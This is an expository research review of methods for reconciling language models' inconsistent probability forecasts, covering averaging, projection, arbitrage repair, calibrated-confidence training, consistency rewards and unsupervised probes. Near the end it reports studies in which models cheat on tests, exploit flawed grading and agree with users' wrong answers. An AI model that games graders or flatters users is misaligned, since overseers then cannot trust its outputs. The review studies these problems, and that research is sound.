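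Ignoring what a source implies can matter as much as counting it twice. One of Hess and Levine's numerical examples, recast here as dates for a bill, has two forecasters. The first gives a 0.5 chance that the bill passes by the end of summer and 0.9 that it passes by the end of autumn. The second gives 0.3 for passing by the end of summer, 0.2 for passing during summer or autumn, and 0.6 for not passing by the end of autumn. The first forecaster gives no number for "summer or autumn", but its two answers imply a 0.4 chance for autumn alone, and so at least 0.4 for summer or autumn. Methods that use only the stated numbers give a combined chance of 0.22 or 0.25 for summer or autumn, while methods that also count the implied numbers give between 0.41 and 0.47.

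An analyst could treat each session with a model as one forecaster, so that a session with ten answers gets no more weight than a session with two. But Hess and Levine assume that each forecaster is coherent, so the analyst would first have to resolve any conflicts within each session.

Fixing the list of wordings before seeing the answers is also important, because otherwise someone could try a few dozen wordings of the bill question and reach almost any estimate between 50% and 70% by choosing which to keep.

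### Asking the related questions together

Another method is to put all the related questions in one prompt and let the model reconcile its answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that this removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. It should work well against errors the model makes only because it sees each question alone, such as mishandling a "not" that is obvious when the question appears next to its negation.

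Asking for both probabilities in one prompt assumes that the model uses all its relevant information to settle the conflict, but it may only make later answers fit the first one. Suppose it gives a 70% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing when the prompt asks about passing first, but 50% for each when the prompt asks about failing first. Each reply is coherent, but the two replies conflict, which only becomes visible by asking in both orders. There is some evidence for this concern. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, negation failures fell, but large conflicts between paraphrases became more common.

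Joint answers also hide the original disagreement, so it is worth collecting the separate answers first.

### Projecting onto the coherent set

Averaging requires several answers about one event. Projection replaces a larger set of related answers with the nearest coherent set. Hess and Levine describe how to do this for any finite list of statements.

The analyst lists the possible outcomes in enough detail to settle every statement. Each outcome becomes a point, with a coordinate of 1 for every statement it makes true and 0 for the rest. These points are the corners of the region of coherent estimates, a solid with flat faces called a polytope. For the statements "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the outcomes are the points (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the polytope is a tetrahedron. Each face corresponds to an inequality that the estimates must satisfy. One of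 them is

$$P(\text{warm})+P(\text{rainy})-P(\text{warm and rainy})\le 1$$

The analyst then chooses a function ℓ that measures how far a new estimate p is from the model's answer q, and looks for the coherent set with the smallest total loss,

$$L(p,q)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(p_i,q_i)$$

where the weights w express how much to trust each answer. If ℓ is strictly convex, and at least one coherent set has a finite loss, there is exactly one best set. If two sets tied, the set halfway between them would also be coherent and would have a lower loss.

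Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to warm, 0.6 to rainy and 0.2 to both. These answers imply that the probability of warm or rainy is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is impossible. The nearest coherent estimates, using squared distance and equal weights, are 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233, so each answer moves by 3.3 percentage points. Software can find the solution for larger sets of statements, but the computation grows quickly because ten logically unconnected statements have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false.

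Projection removes only the part of an error that makes the answers incoherent. Suppose a model's probability that a bill will pass is too high by e₁, and its probability that the bill will fail is too high by e₂. After projection by squared distance, the estimate for passing is too high by (e₁ − e₂)/2. If a tendency to agree has added ten points to both answers, the errors cancel. If only the answer for failing was too high, by twenty points, the projected estimate for passing is ten points too low. If the bill has a 30% chance of passing and the model answers 0.9 for passing and 0.1 for failing, its answers are coherent and projection leaves them unchanged.

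Hess and Levine also suggest applying the method inside a language model. They build on a 2022 technique by Collin Burns and colleagues, which trains a probe, a simple function that turns the model's internal activity on reading a statement into a probability. If q is the probe's output for a statement and q′ its output for the negation, training minimizes

$$(q+q'-1)^2+\min(q,q')^2$$

The first term is a squared-distance measure of incoherence. The second favors probabilities near 0 or 1, because otherwise a probe that always produced 0.5 would get a perfect score. Hess and Levine propose replacing the first term with the distance from the coherent set, measured over many related statements, wordings and probes at once. If that distance stayed large, either the model would have no settled beliefs about those statements or the probes would have failed to find them. Hess and Levine didn't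 try this on a language model.

### A pair of answers for which the rule matters

For answers of 0.7 and 0.5, the common rules give chances of passing between 0.583 and 0.604, and few decisions would depend on the difference. The choice of rule matters more near 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives a 0.99 chance that a dam will survive a flood and a 0.11 chance that it won't, which implies a 0.89 chance of survival.

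| Rule | Calculation | Chance of survival | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalise | 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.11) | 0.90 | 10% |
| Average | (0.99 + 0.89) / 2 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Average the log-odds | odds of √(99 × 8.09) = 28.3 to 1 | 0.966 | 3.4% |

An insurer that used the first rule would charge about three times as much for the risk as one that used the third.

The last two rules are both projections. Squared distance leads to the ordinary average. Averaging the log-odds comes from a loss called binary Kullback–Leibler divergence,

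$$\ell(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect under the logarithmic rule for reporting q when the true probability is p. Swapping p and q in this formula brings back the ordinary average for a statement and its negation, as Hess and Levine show.

One way to choose a method is by the score that will grade the estimates. The log-odds average reduces the total logarithmic penalty on the two answers by 0.057 whether or not the dam survives, but if the dam fails, it raises the total Brier penalty from 1.772 to 1.866. The ordinary average improves both scores in both outcomes, because both penalties are convex in the reported probability, so the penalty for an average is never higher than the average of the penalties. However, its guaranteed improvement under the logarithmic rule is only 0.003, which is the gain if the dam survives.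 Renormalising makes both scores worse if the dam survives, which is much the likelier outcome under both of the model's answers.

The cause of the conflict would be a better basis for choosing a rule, but nobody knows it. Each rule exactly corrects one kind of bias shared by the answers. Renormalising is right if the model inflates every probability by the same proportion, here a tenth. Averaging is right if the model adds the same number of points to each, here five, and averaging the log-odds is right if the model adds the same amount to each in log-odds, here 1.25. The first two biases can't apply to every probability, because either would push a true probability of 0.97 above 1. This favours averaging the log-odds for extreme probabilities, although a real bias may not follow any of these patterns.

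Hess and Levine offer another reason to use the swapped divergence. If each source reports how often the event occurred in a set of independent trials, the swapped divergence gives the most likely true probability, with each source weighted by its number of trials. This assumption fits answer frequencies fairly well. If 0.99 and 0.11 were shares of 100 replies each, 188 of the 200 replies would favour survival, giving an estimate of 0.94. The argument is much weaker for stated probabilities, because they aren't counts.

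Averaging log-odds also has a practical weakness, which is that the result depends heavily on the most extreme answer. Answers that imply 0.9999 and 0.5 average to 0.75, but their log-odds average is 0.99. If the analyst first limits all answers to between 0.01 and 0.99, the log-odds average drops to 0.91. Few people would trust a model's choice between writing 0.99 and 0.9999 enough to let it change the estimate that much. *Latent Coherence* used these limits when it measured gaps in log-odds, and 6.6% to 9.6% of answers, depending on the model, were at or beyond them, so the choice of limits matters.

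Results on resolved questions would be a better basis for choosing a rule than any of these arguments. The only experiment in Hess and Levine's paper involves guessing a missing letter in a word from a pair of letter-frequency tables. The rules based on binary divergence ranked the right letter first about 34% of the time, and those based on the swapped version about 33%. This is no real evidence for using either kind of rule to combine a language model's forecasts. Without a track record, the ordinary average is a reasonable default, and an analyst should also calculate the log-odds average when an answer is close to 0 or 1. If the decision depends on which rule is used, the model's answers don't firmly support it.

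### What the dominance guarantee leaves out

The dominance theorem guarantees that replacing 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the total Brier penalty whether or not the bill passes, but not that it lowers the penalty on each answer. If the bill passes, the penalty on the second answer drops from 0.25 to 0.16, but the penalty on the first rises from 0.09 to 0.16, so a user who asked only whether the bill would pass gets a worse forecast.

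There is a simple formula for this. Let S₁ be the Brier penalty on the direct answer, S₂ the penalty on the answer about the negation, and g the gap between their sum and 1. After averaging, the penalty on the direct question is

$$\frac{S_1+S_2}{2}-\frac{g^2}{4}$$

For the bill, this is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 − 0.01 = 0.16 if it passes. Averaging improves on the direct answer only if S₂ − S₁ is less than g²/2, which is 0.02 here. Over many questions, averaging helps when the model answers the related questions better than the direct one, or nearly as well. If models answer negated questions noticeably worse, perhaps because people rarely ask them, averaging can make the estimate less accurate than the direct answer.

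On average, 0.6 is a better answer than 0.7 if the true chance of passing, which nobody knows, is below 65%. The new answer for failing is better than the old one if the true chance of passing is above 55%. Both answers improve only if that chance is between 55% and 65%. Outside that range, one improves and the other gets worse.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built an automatic version of this kind of repair. When ArbitrageForecaster receives a question, it

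1. writes the related questions that make up one of the consistency checks, such as the question's negation;
2. asks an underlying model each of them separately;
3. finds the prices at which a trader would secure the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers;
4. returns the trader's price for the original question.

Paleka and colleagues show that for paraphrases and negations, the price is the log-odds average, so the system would return 0.604 for the bill. Other checks don't reduce to an average. With the product rule, for example, the price depends on all three answers separately.

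This procedure doesn't guarantee coherent outputs, because the system adjusts the answer to each question using that question's own set of related questions. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two answers and returns about 0.55 for the original question. For the first paraphrase, it combines the last two answers and returns about 0.65, so the two estimates still differ by about 0.1, as the original answers did.

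Repeating the process can help. A second-level system uses the first-level system in place of the underlying model, a third-level system uses the second, and so on. If the check pairs one question with another, each level doubles the number of answers needed, so four levels can require 16 answers from the underlying model for one forecast, plus the calls that write the questions.

Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions, all built on GPT-4o-mini, with up to four levels of recursion or four repetitions. The versions targeted negation, paraphrase, both together, or the check that compares a direct estimate with one built from conditional cases. Each version became more consistent on the checks it targeted, and deeper recursion increased the gain. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for the conditional check. Targeting paraphrase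 as well as negation didn't undo the improvement on negation.

That order makes sense. The negation of a negation is the original question, so both questions use the same pair of answers and the repairs agree. A paraphrase of a paraphrase is usually a third wording, as in the example above, so the repairs can use different answers. The conditional check is even less settled because the system must choose another event to condition on, and there are countless candidates.

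The repaired forecasters didn't do consistently better on checks they hadn't targeted, and their forecasts weren't reliably more accurate. The formula in the previous section shows why a gain in accuracy would be hard to see. If the two original answers are equally accurate, closing a gap of 0.1 by averaging lowers the Brier score by at most 0.0025, and the forecasters in the study mostly scored around 0.2. Slightly less accurate answers to negated or reworded questions would cancel that gain.

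These runs show that a forecaster can become much more consistent on a chosen check without becoming better at forecasting. They were preliminary and used one small model from 2024, so they don't show that such repairs never improve accuracy. A stronger model repaired against all ten checks might do better, and Paleka and colleagues were cautiously optimistic that the consistency gains would extend to that case.

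### Building the estimate from its parts

Averaging and projection both use the direct answer, but an analyst can also discard it and build the estimate from cases. In the earlier by-election example, the analyst would report the 0.64 implied by the conditional estimates instead of the direct 0.70. This method assumes that the cases cover every possibility without overlapping, that their weights are right, and that the model's estimates for the cases are more accurate than its direct answer. It avoids errors the model makes when combining the cases itself, but any errors in the weights or the case estimates carry over into the result.

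Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested the approach on estimates about populations. They repeatedly split a population in two, forming a tree of smaller and smaller groups. They described each group to a model in words, asked for an estimate, and averaged the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population. Across several subjects and current frontier models, the result often changed with how finely they divided the population, which by the law of total probability it shouldn't.

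Wolf and colleagues studied prompts that describe a type of person and found that totals built from estimates for finer groups were often closer to real human data than the model's direct estimate for the population. They call this the macro fallacy. It persisted when they changed the tree of subgroups or the estimation task, and implicit prompting recovered part of the benefit of building up from subgroups. They conclude that the models contain relevant information about subgroups but don't reliably use it when estimating for the whole population.

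A better total is only indirect evidence of knowledge about subgroups. Suppose 40% of younger people and 60% of older people support a policy, and the groups are the same size. A model that swaps these figures still gets the right total of 50%. A rebuilt total also combines many answers, so some of its advantage could come from ordinary averaging. An analyst can separate the two effects by comparing the rebuilt total with an average of the same number of direct answers.

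Simulations sometimes reverse the differences between subgroups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared the opinions of simulated citizens with a survey of real ones. In 110 comparisons of how much two demographic groups favoured a position, the simulated difference matched the direction of the survey's in 49 and reversed it in 51, with 10 ties. For gaps larger than five points, the simulation got the direction wrong more often than right. A total built from such groups might still be accurate, but the estimates for individual groups are too unreliable to use on their own.

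*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models matched a group's spread of answers much better when asked directly for the distribution than when asked for a single answer. Weighting the groups by their real shares of the population hardly changed the match. It therefore seems better to ask a model what percentage of older voters support a policy than to ask it many times to answer as one older voter.

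For ordinary probability questions, the rebuilt estimate isn't always more accurate than the direct answer. *Latent Coherence* used puzzles with exact correct probabilities, so it could check which estimate was closer when the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds. Errors in the table are also in log-odds.

| Model | Cases | Error of direct estimate | Error of rebuilt estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
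| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 |

Rebuilding would have improved Gemini's estimates, since the rebuilt one was closer in 64% of these conflicts, but it would have made Claude Haiku's and DeepSeek's worse. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had too few large conflicts to compare. The samples are small but enough to rule out a general preference for either method. DeepSeek's errors came mainly from the weights, which are the probabilities it gave to the cases themselves. An analyst who has good weights from another source, such as census figures, should use them. For a by-election no such figures exist, and the model's guess at the weights may be the weakest part of the calculation.

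### Whose estimate the combined number is

An analyst arrived at the 60% chance of the bill passing, a figure the model never gave, by choosing the questions, giving them equal weight and picking a rule for combining the answers. Calling the result the model's estimate assumes that the model has a single credence and that its answers are that credence plus errors, which the rule cancels.

New questions can partly test that assumption. If the model's estimate is 60% and the errors come from wording, fresh wordings about passing should give answers scattered around 60%. If they keep giving 70%, while fresh wordings about failing keep giving 50%, neither set of answers fits an estimate of 60%. The model's underlying estimate could still be 60%, with a stable bias in its answers, but averaging alone can't establish that. If the weights come from a census, the case for calling the result the model's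 own estimate is weaker still, because the model supplied only some of the information.

Someone who only needs a good forecast can leave this issue open and treat the model, the questions and the combining rule together as one forecaster. They can then use its Brier score on resolved questions to judge whether to trust it, as long as nobody changes the rule after seeing the results.

Even then, it helps to know how large the original conflict was. In *Latent Coherence*, larger gaps between the direct and rebuilt estimates were associated with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5 in log-odds, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap is still a useful warning because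 it is available before the outcome is known. Reporting the estimate as "60%, from answers that implied 70% and 50%" instead of just "60%" preserves that warning.

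## Training with accuracy scores and consistency rewards

Averaging and projection work on answers that a model has already given. Training can change the answers themselves, so that someone who asks only whether the bill will pass gets a better estimate. A trainer can reward each probability for being close to the outcome, or reward a set of answers for agreeing with one another. A third approach looks for a consistent set of beliefs in what the model has already learned. Only the first approach needs known outcomes, but the other two can go badly wrong without them.

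### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

The usual reward for training a reasoning model is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing costs nothing under this reward, so a model has no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q along with its answer, and they added a Brier penalty. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

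$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

A correct answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 0.9 confidence and −0.01 at 0.1 confidence.

If an answer has a chance p of being correct, its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model therefore does best by stating a confidence of p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

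Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would bring this problem back, even with the correctness term, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An answer with an even chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0. The Brier penalty is enough on its own for a question like the one about the bill, because the event is fixed and the model only has to give its probability.

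Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other question sets | Calibration error, six other question sets |
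|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training. On other subjects it halved the error, but what remained was still large. Training on maths problems gave a similar result, with the calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

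A second model trained to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. On maths, it separated correct answers from wrong ones better than the Brier-trained model did. But this method requires training and running two models.

### What outcome training does for consistency

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences in different answers were consistent. They sampled many answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be correct, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. After training with the Brier term, the totals on HotpotQA clustered around 1. On other question sets they were above 1, but much closer to it than the totals for the model trained only on correctness. The model trained with the Brier term could still be highly confident in two contradictory answers.

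Some conflict is likely to remain because the reward scores each answer separately, so outcome training reduces incoherence only by reducing error. Suppose 70% of bills like this one pass. A model that learned this perfectly would give 0.7 for passing and 0.3 for failing, which are coherent. If one imperfect model gives 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives 0.8 and 0.4, each answer is 0.1 away from the true frequency. Both models therefore get the same average Brier penalty, although only the first is coherent.

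The evidence on how much training for accuracy improves consistency is mixed. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced arbitrage profits on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, even though the reward didn't mention consistency. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found the opposite in a small model trained on simple facts. Its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but the median profit guaranteed by betting against its answers to a statement and its negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.282. The results may differ because the small model learned to answer one form of question without learning how the forms relate.

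Outcome training also requires questions with known answers. A trainer can use questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, but many of the forecasts people want are about events decades away or claims that nobody can check.

### Rewarding answers for agreeing

A coherence reward needs only related questions, which a computer can generate in any quantity. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard training can't correct many failures of language models because it scores each input separately. They propose maximizing

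$$\text{task score}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi]$$

where φ grades a group of answers together (for instance, 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't) and λ sets how much consistency counts. The same formula covers reworded questions, contradictory facts and answers that shift with the user's opinion. Pres and colleagues hope that training on some consistency relations will make models respect others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones. This is a proposal, and they present it as an open question when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes it too rigid.

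Andrews, who also co-wrote the stock-market study, proposes using that study's measure of incoherence, the largest guaranteed profit, as the penalty. If the penalty is zero, the same answers would pass any other coherence test. Andrews suggests asking each question in several wordings within a batch, so that the penalty also covers conflicts between wordings. The paper contains no experiments.

For the bill, the penalty is 0.10, and lowering either answer by the same amount reduces the penalty equally. If the true chance of passing is 70%, the right correction is to lower the answer for failing from 0.5 to 0.3. But the model can also eliminate the penalty by lowering its correct answer for passing from 0.7 to 0.5.

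Dragonevskiy gives a reason for such a penalty. Suppose half the articles about the bill are by an author who always predicts that it will pass, and half are by one who always predicts that it will fail. The first author writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. A model that predicted this text perfectly would give passing a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A bettor trading at those probabilities could pay 40 dollars after an informal question for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the bill passes, then sell it for 60 dollars after a formal question. Both probabilities are correct as predictions of the text, because style is evidence of who wrote it. But a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the bill will pass, and training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the conflict between the two probabilities.

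Dragonevskiy also tested a penalty of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The questions were about real facts, such as capitals and mountain heights, and about fictional things. In the control runs, the model was trained only on the correct answers to factual questions. In the other runs, it was also penalized by an amount equal to the profit a trader could guarantee from two kinds of pairs: a statement and its negation, and the same statement in a Russian and an English question format.

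On new statements, the median profit from negation pairs was 0.003 with the penalty, compared with 0.331 in the control group. The average profit between formats fell from 0.094 to 0.043. But accuracy on new facts was lower with the penalty (79% against 86%), and two of the four runs became consistent by giving probabilities that did not track the truth. Those two runs did no better than chance on questions that required combining several comparisons.

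### Searching for beliefs without labels

The methods so far reward what a model reports. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) instead tried to use a model's internal activity to find what it has learned about the truth. Hess and Levine proposed to extend this technique, called Contrast-Consistent Search.

The method writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's internal activity at the end of each text. It subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from the activity for each one, and does the same for the "No" texts. This makes it harder for a probe trained on the results to simply detect the final word. Finally, it trains the probe to give the two texts in each pair probabilities q and q′ that minimize (q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)² on average.

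The second term, which rules out constant answers of 0.5, also makes the method a poor source of credences. For a bill with a 60% chance of passing, the accurate pair of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have almost none. Contrast-Consistent Search suits questions with a definite answer that the model may know.

The probes' accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' direct answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment for their bias towards particular answers, and probes trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. This suggested that a probe might recover correct information from a model even when the model's output is wrong.

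Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can achieve the best possible loss, zero, by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, it could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if the question mentions money, and the reverse if it doesn't. The loss would be zero because the two numbers would always sum to 1 and one of them would always be 0.

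The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the reviews were positive dropped to chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict what Alice thought. This is a serious problem for recovering a model's own estimate, because if a prompt includes the user's opinion, a probe could learn to predict that instead.

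The coherence term may have contributed little to these results. A standard statistical technique without this term, which finds the direction in which the two texts differ most, made similar predictions in these experiments. The results can also depend on the probe's random starting point. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, a 2025 reworking of the method, reports that the probe's accuracy on one set of questions about logical inference ranged from 49% to 90% across runs.

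### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement than consistency under negation. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a collection of claims as true or false and grades the whole set of labels by

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ the other labelled claims})-I$$

P is the probability the model gives to label yᵢ for claim xᵢ, given the other claims and their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognizes, such as mathematical correctness. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the sum and I.

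No computer could try every possible set of labels, so the method searches for a set with a high U. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest model probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if U rises. To help it escape a poor starting point, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but does so less often as the search goes on. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

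The results were much better than those of Contrast-Consistent Search, and close to those of training on the correct labels.

| Task | Contrast-Consistent Search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Training on provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
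| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, although it was worse at maths and coding.

The method's main limit is that the concept must already be salient to the model. In a test of this limit, the better of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun". The method did no better than chance, since nothing in the model's idea of a good poem would lead it to that rule. Counting contradictions matters more on some tasks than others. Without that count, the search almost always gave every example the same label when the task was comparing replies, but rarely did so on common misconceptions.

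*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of how such a method can improve accuracy without labeled data. It treats the pretrained model as a measure of simplicity, so the most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description given what the model learned from text. Choosing that set protects against overfitting. On this account, the information about what is true comes from the training text, so a widespread, well-organized misconception in that text could also have a short description.

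Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods on harder data. They replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with a related method that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples, then labels them again with its own earlier labels in the prompt. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

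Another of their tests, which is closer to forecasting, mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method should be unsure about the value judgements, but the methods were about as confident on those as on the maths. Internal Coherence Maximization wasn't part of this test, but its labels are only true or false, so it has no direct way to express a 60% chance.

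### Perfectly consistent and wrong

All these consistency objectives share a weakness, which appears even with two questions about each bill. Suppose again that 70% of bills pass. The table compares four models by the largest guaranteed profit, the loss used in Contrast-Consistent Search and the average Brier score on both questions. Lower is better in every column.

| Answers for passing and failing | Guaranteed profit | Contrast-Consistent Search loss | Average Brier score |
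|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A model that gives every bill no chance of passing scores as well on guaranteed profit as the accurate model in the last row, and better than the original model with its 0.7 and 0.5. It has the best Contrast-Consistent Search loss of the four. Asking more questions wouldn't expose its inaccuracy, because a model can answer every question as though the legislature had just been abolished. It would then give 0 to passing by June, 0 to passing by December and 1 to never passing. These answers describe one possible world, so they satisfy every law of probability.

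Constant answers of 50% are easier to catch, because three exclusive outcomes at 0.5 each would give a bettor a guaranteed profit of 0.167.

Both kinds of collapse occurred in Dragonevskiy's first experiment. In one, every probability went to 0.5. In the other, the probabilities became extreme and were consistent with one another but no longer matched the facts. This happened even though the model was also trained on correct answers to factual questions, so including some accurate data isn't always enough to prevent collapse.

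Consistency training can also reinforce an existing bias. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have particular flaws, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two of these trained the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. They reduced cheating on tests and other exploitation of flawed grading by 55 and 49 percentage points, but raised the rate at which models agreed with users' wrong answers by 19 and 10 points. These models were often agreeable even without the cue, so the training taught them to be agreeable with it too.

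Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies between samples and strengthens stable behaviour. The evidence for suppression is weaker, because training models on their own single answers, with no consistency step, also reduced the cheating. The evidence for strengthening is limited too, since across the methods that generate training labels, agreement with wrong answers rose by about 20 points in the original Llama models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Still, if a forecaster steadily overrates whatever a question mentions, training its answers about passing to agree across wordings would similarly make the overrating more uniform.

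### Adding outcomes back

Pres and colleagues anticipate these failures and recommend combining consistency with a reward for accuracy or helpfulness. Dragonevskiy's second experiment tested this by adding a Brier penalty on the statements about real things in the trader's pairs, but not on those about fictional things. The first, second and last columns of the table come from this experiment. The third column comes from the first experiment and shows the penalty without the Brier term.

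| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and profit penalty | Facts, profit penalty and Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation pairs, median profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats, average profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

With the Brier term, the model was as accurate as one trained only on facts and far more consistent. Eight of ten runs met the standard for stability. Dragonevskiy also lowered the weight on the trader's profit and kept the saved version of each run that did best on consistency and accuracy on separate questions. The lower weight can't explain the recovery, because four runs at the original weight did just as well, but choosing the best version may have helped.

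A further set of runs kept the Brier term and dropped the profit penalty. Consistency between formats was no better than with facts alone, and the median profit from negation pairs was 0.118. Accuracy scores alone therefore don't replace the penalty, and neither does projecting the answers afterwards. In the untrained model, projection raised accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowered it on reworded pairs from 50.0% to 46.8%.

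Outcomes help most with questions closely linked by logic to the ones they settle. Suppose a trainer can score only forecasts for June. If training on those outcomes moves the model's probability of passing by June to 0.7, the negation rule requires a probability of 0.3 for failing by June. The probability of passing by December only has to be at least 0.7, and the probabilities for an unrelated by-election aren't constrained at all. A trainer who wants to prevent coherent but false probabilities on a subject therefore needs some outcomes from that subject.

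The two rewards also have to be weighted carefully. When Dragonevskiy used the same settings on a model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. All four follow-up runs, which either halved the weight on the trader's profit or raised the weight on the Brier term, were stable. These are small models answering template questions, and nobody has yet shown that the combination works for a frontier model forecasting real events.

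When outcomes are scarce, training might use correct answers to easier questions instead. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training probes on both consistency and simple labelled comparisons of numbers. They also combined many probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. Both ideas helped on some tests, but neither worked reliably.

### Relations and questions kept out of training

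A low violation on the checks used in training shows only that the training worked, so an evaluator needs to test relations that the training didn't use. Dragonevskiy held back questions about ordering, such as whether A is taller than C if A is taller than B and B is taller than C. The average profit on them fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015 afterwards, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. The first experiment also held back conjunctions, which showed no change beyond noise. The gain may have carried over to ordering because the trained pairs used the same words, such as "higher" and "older".

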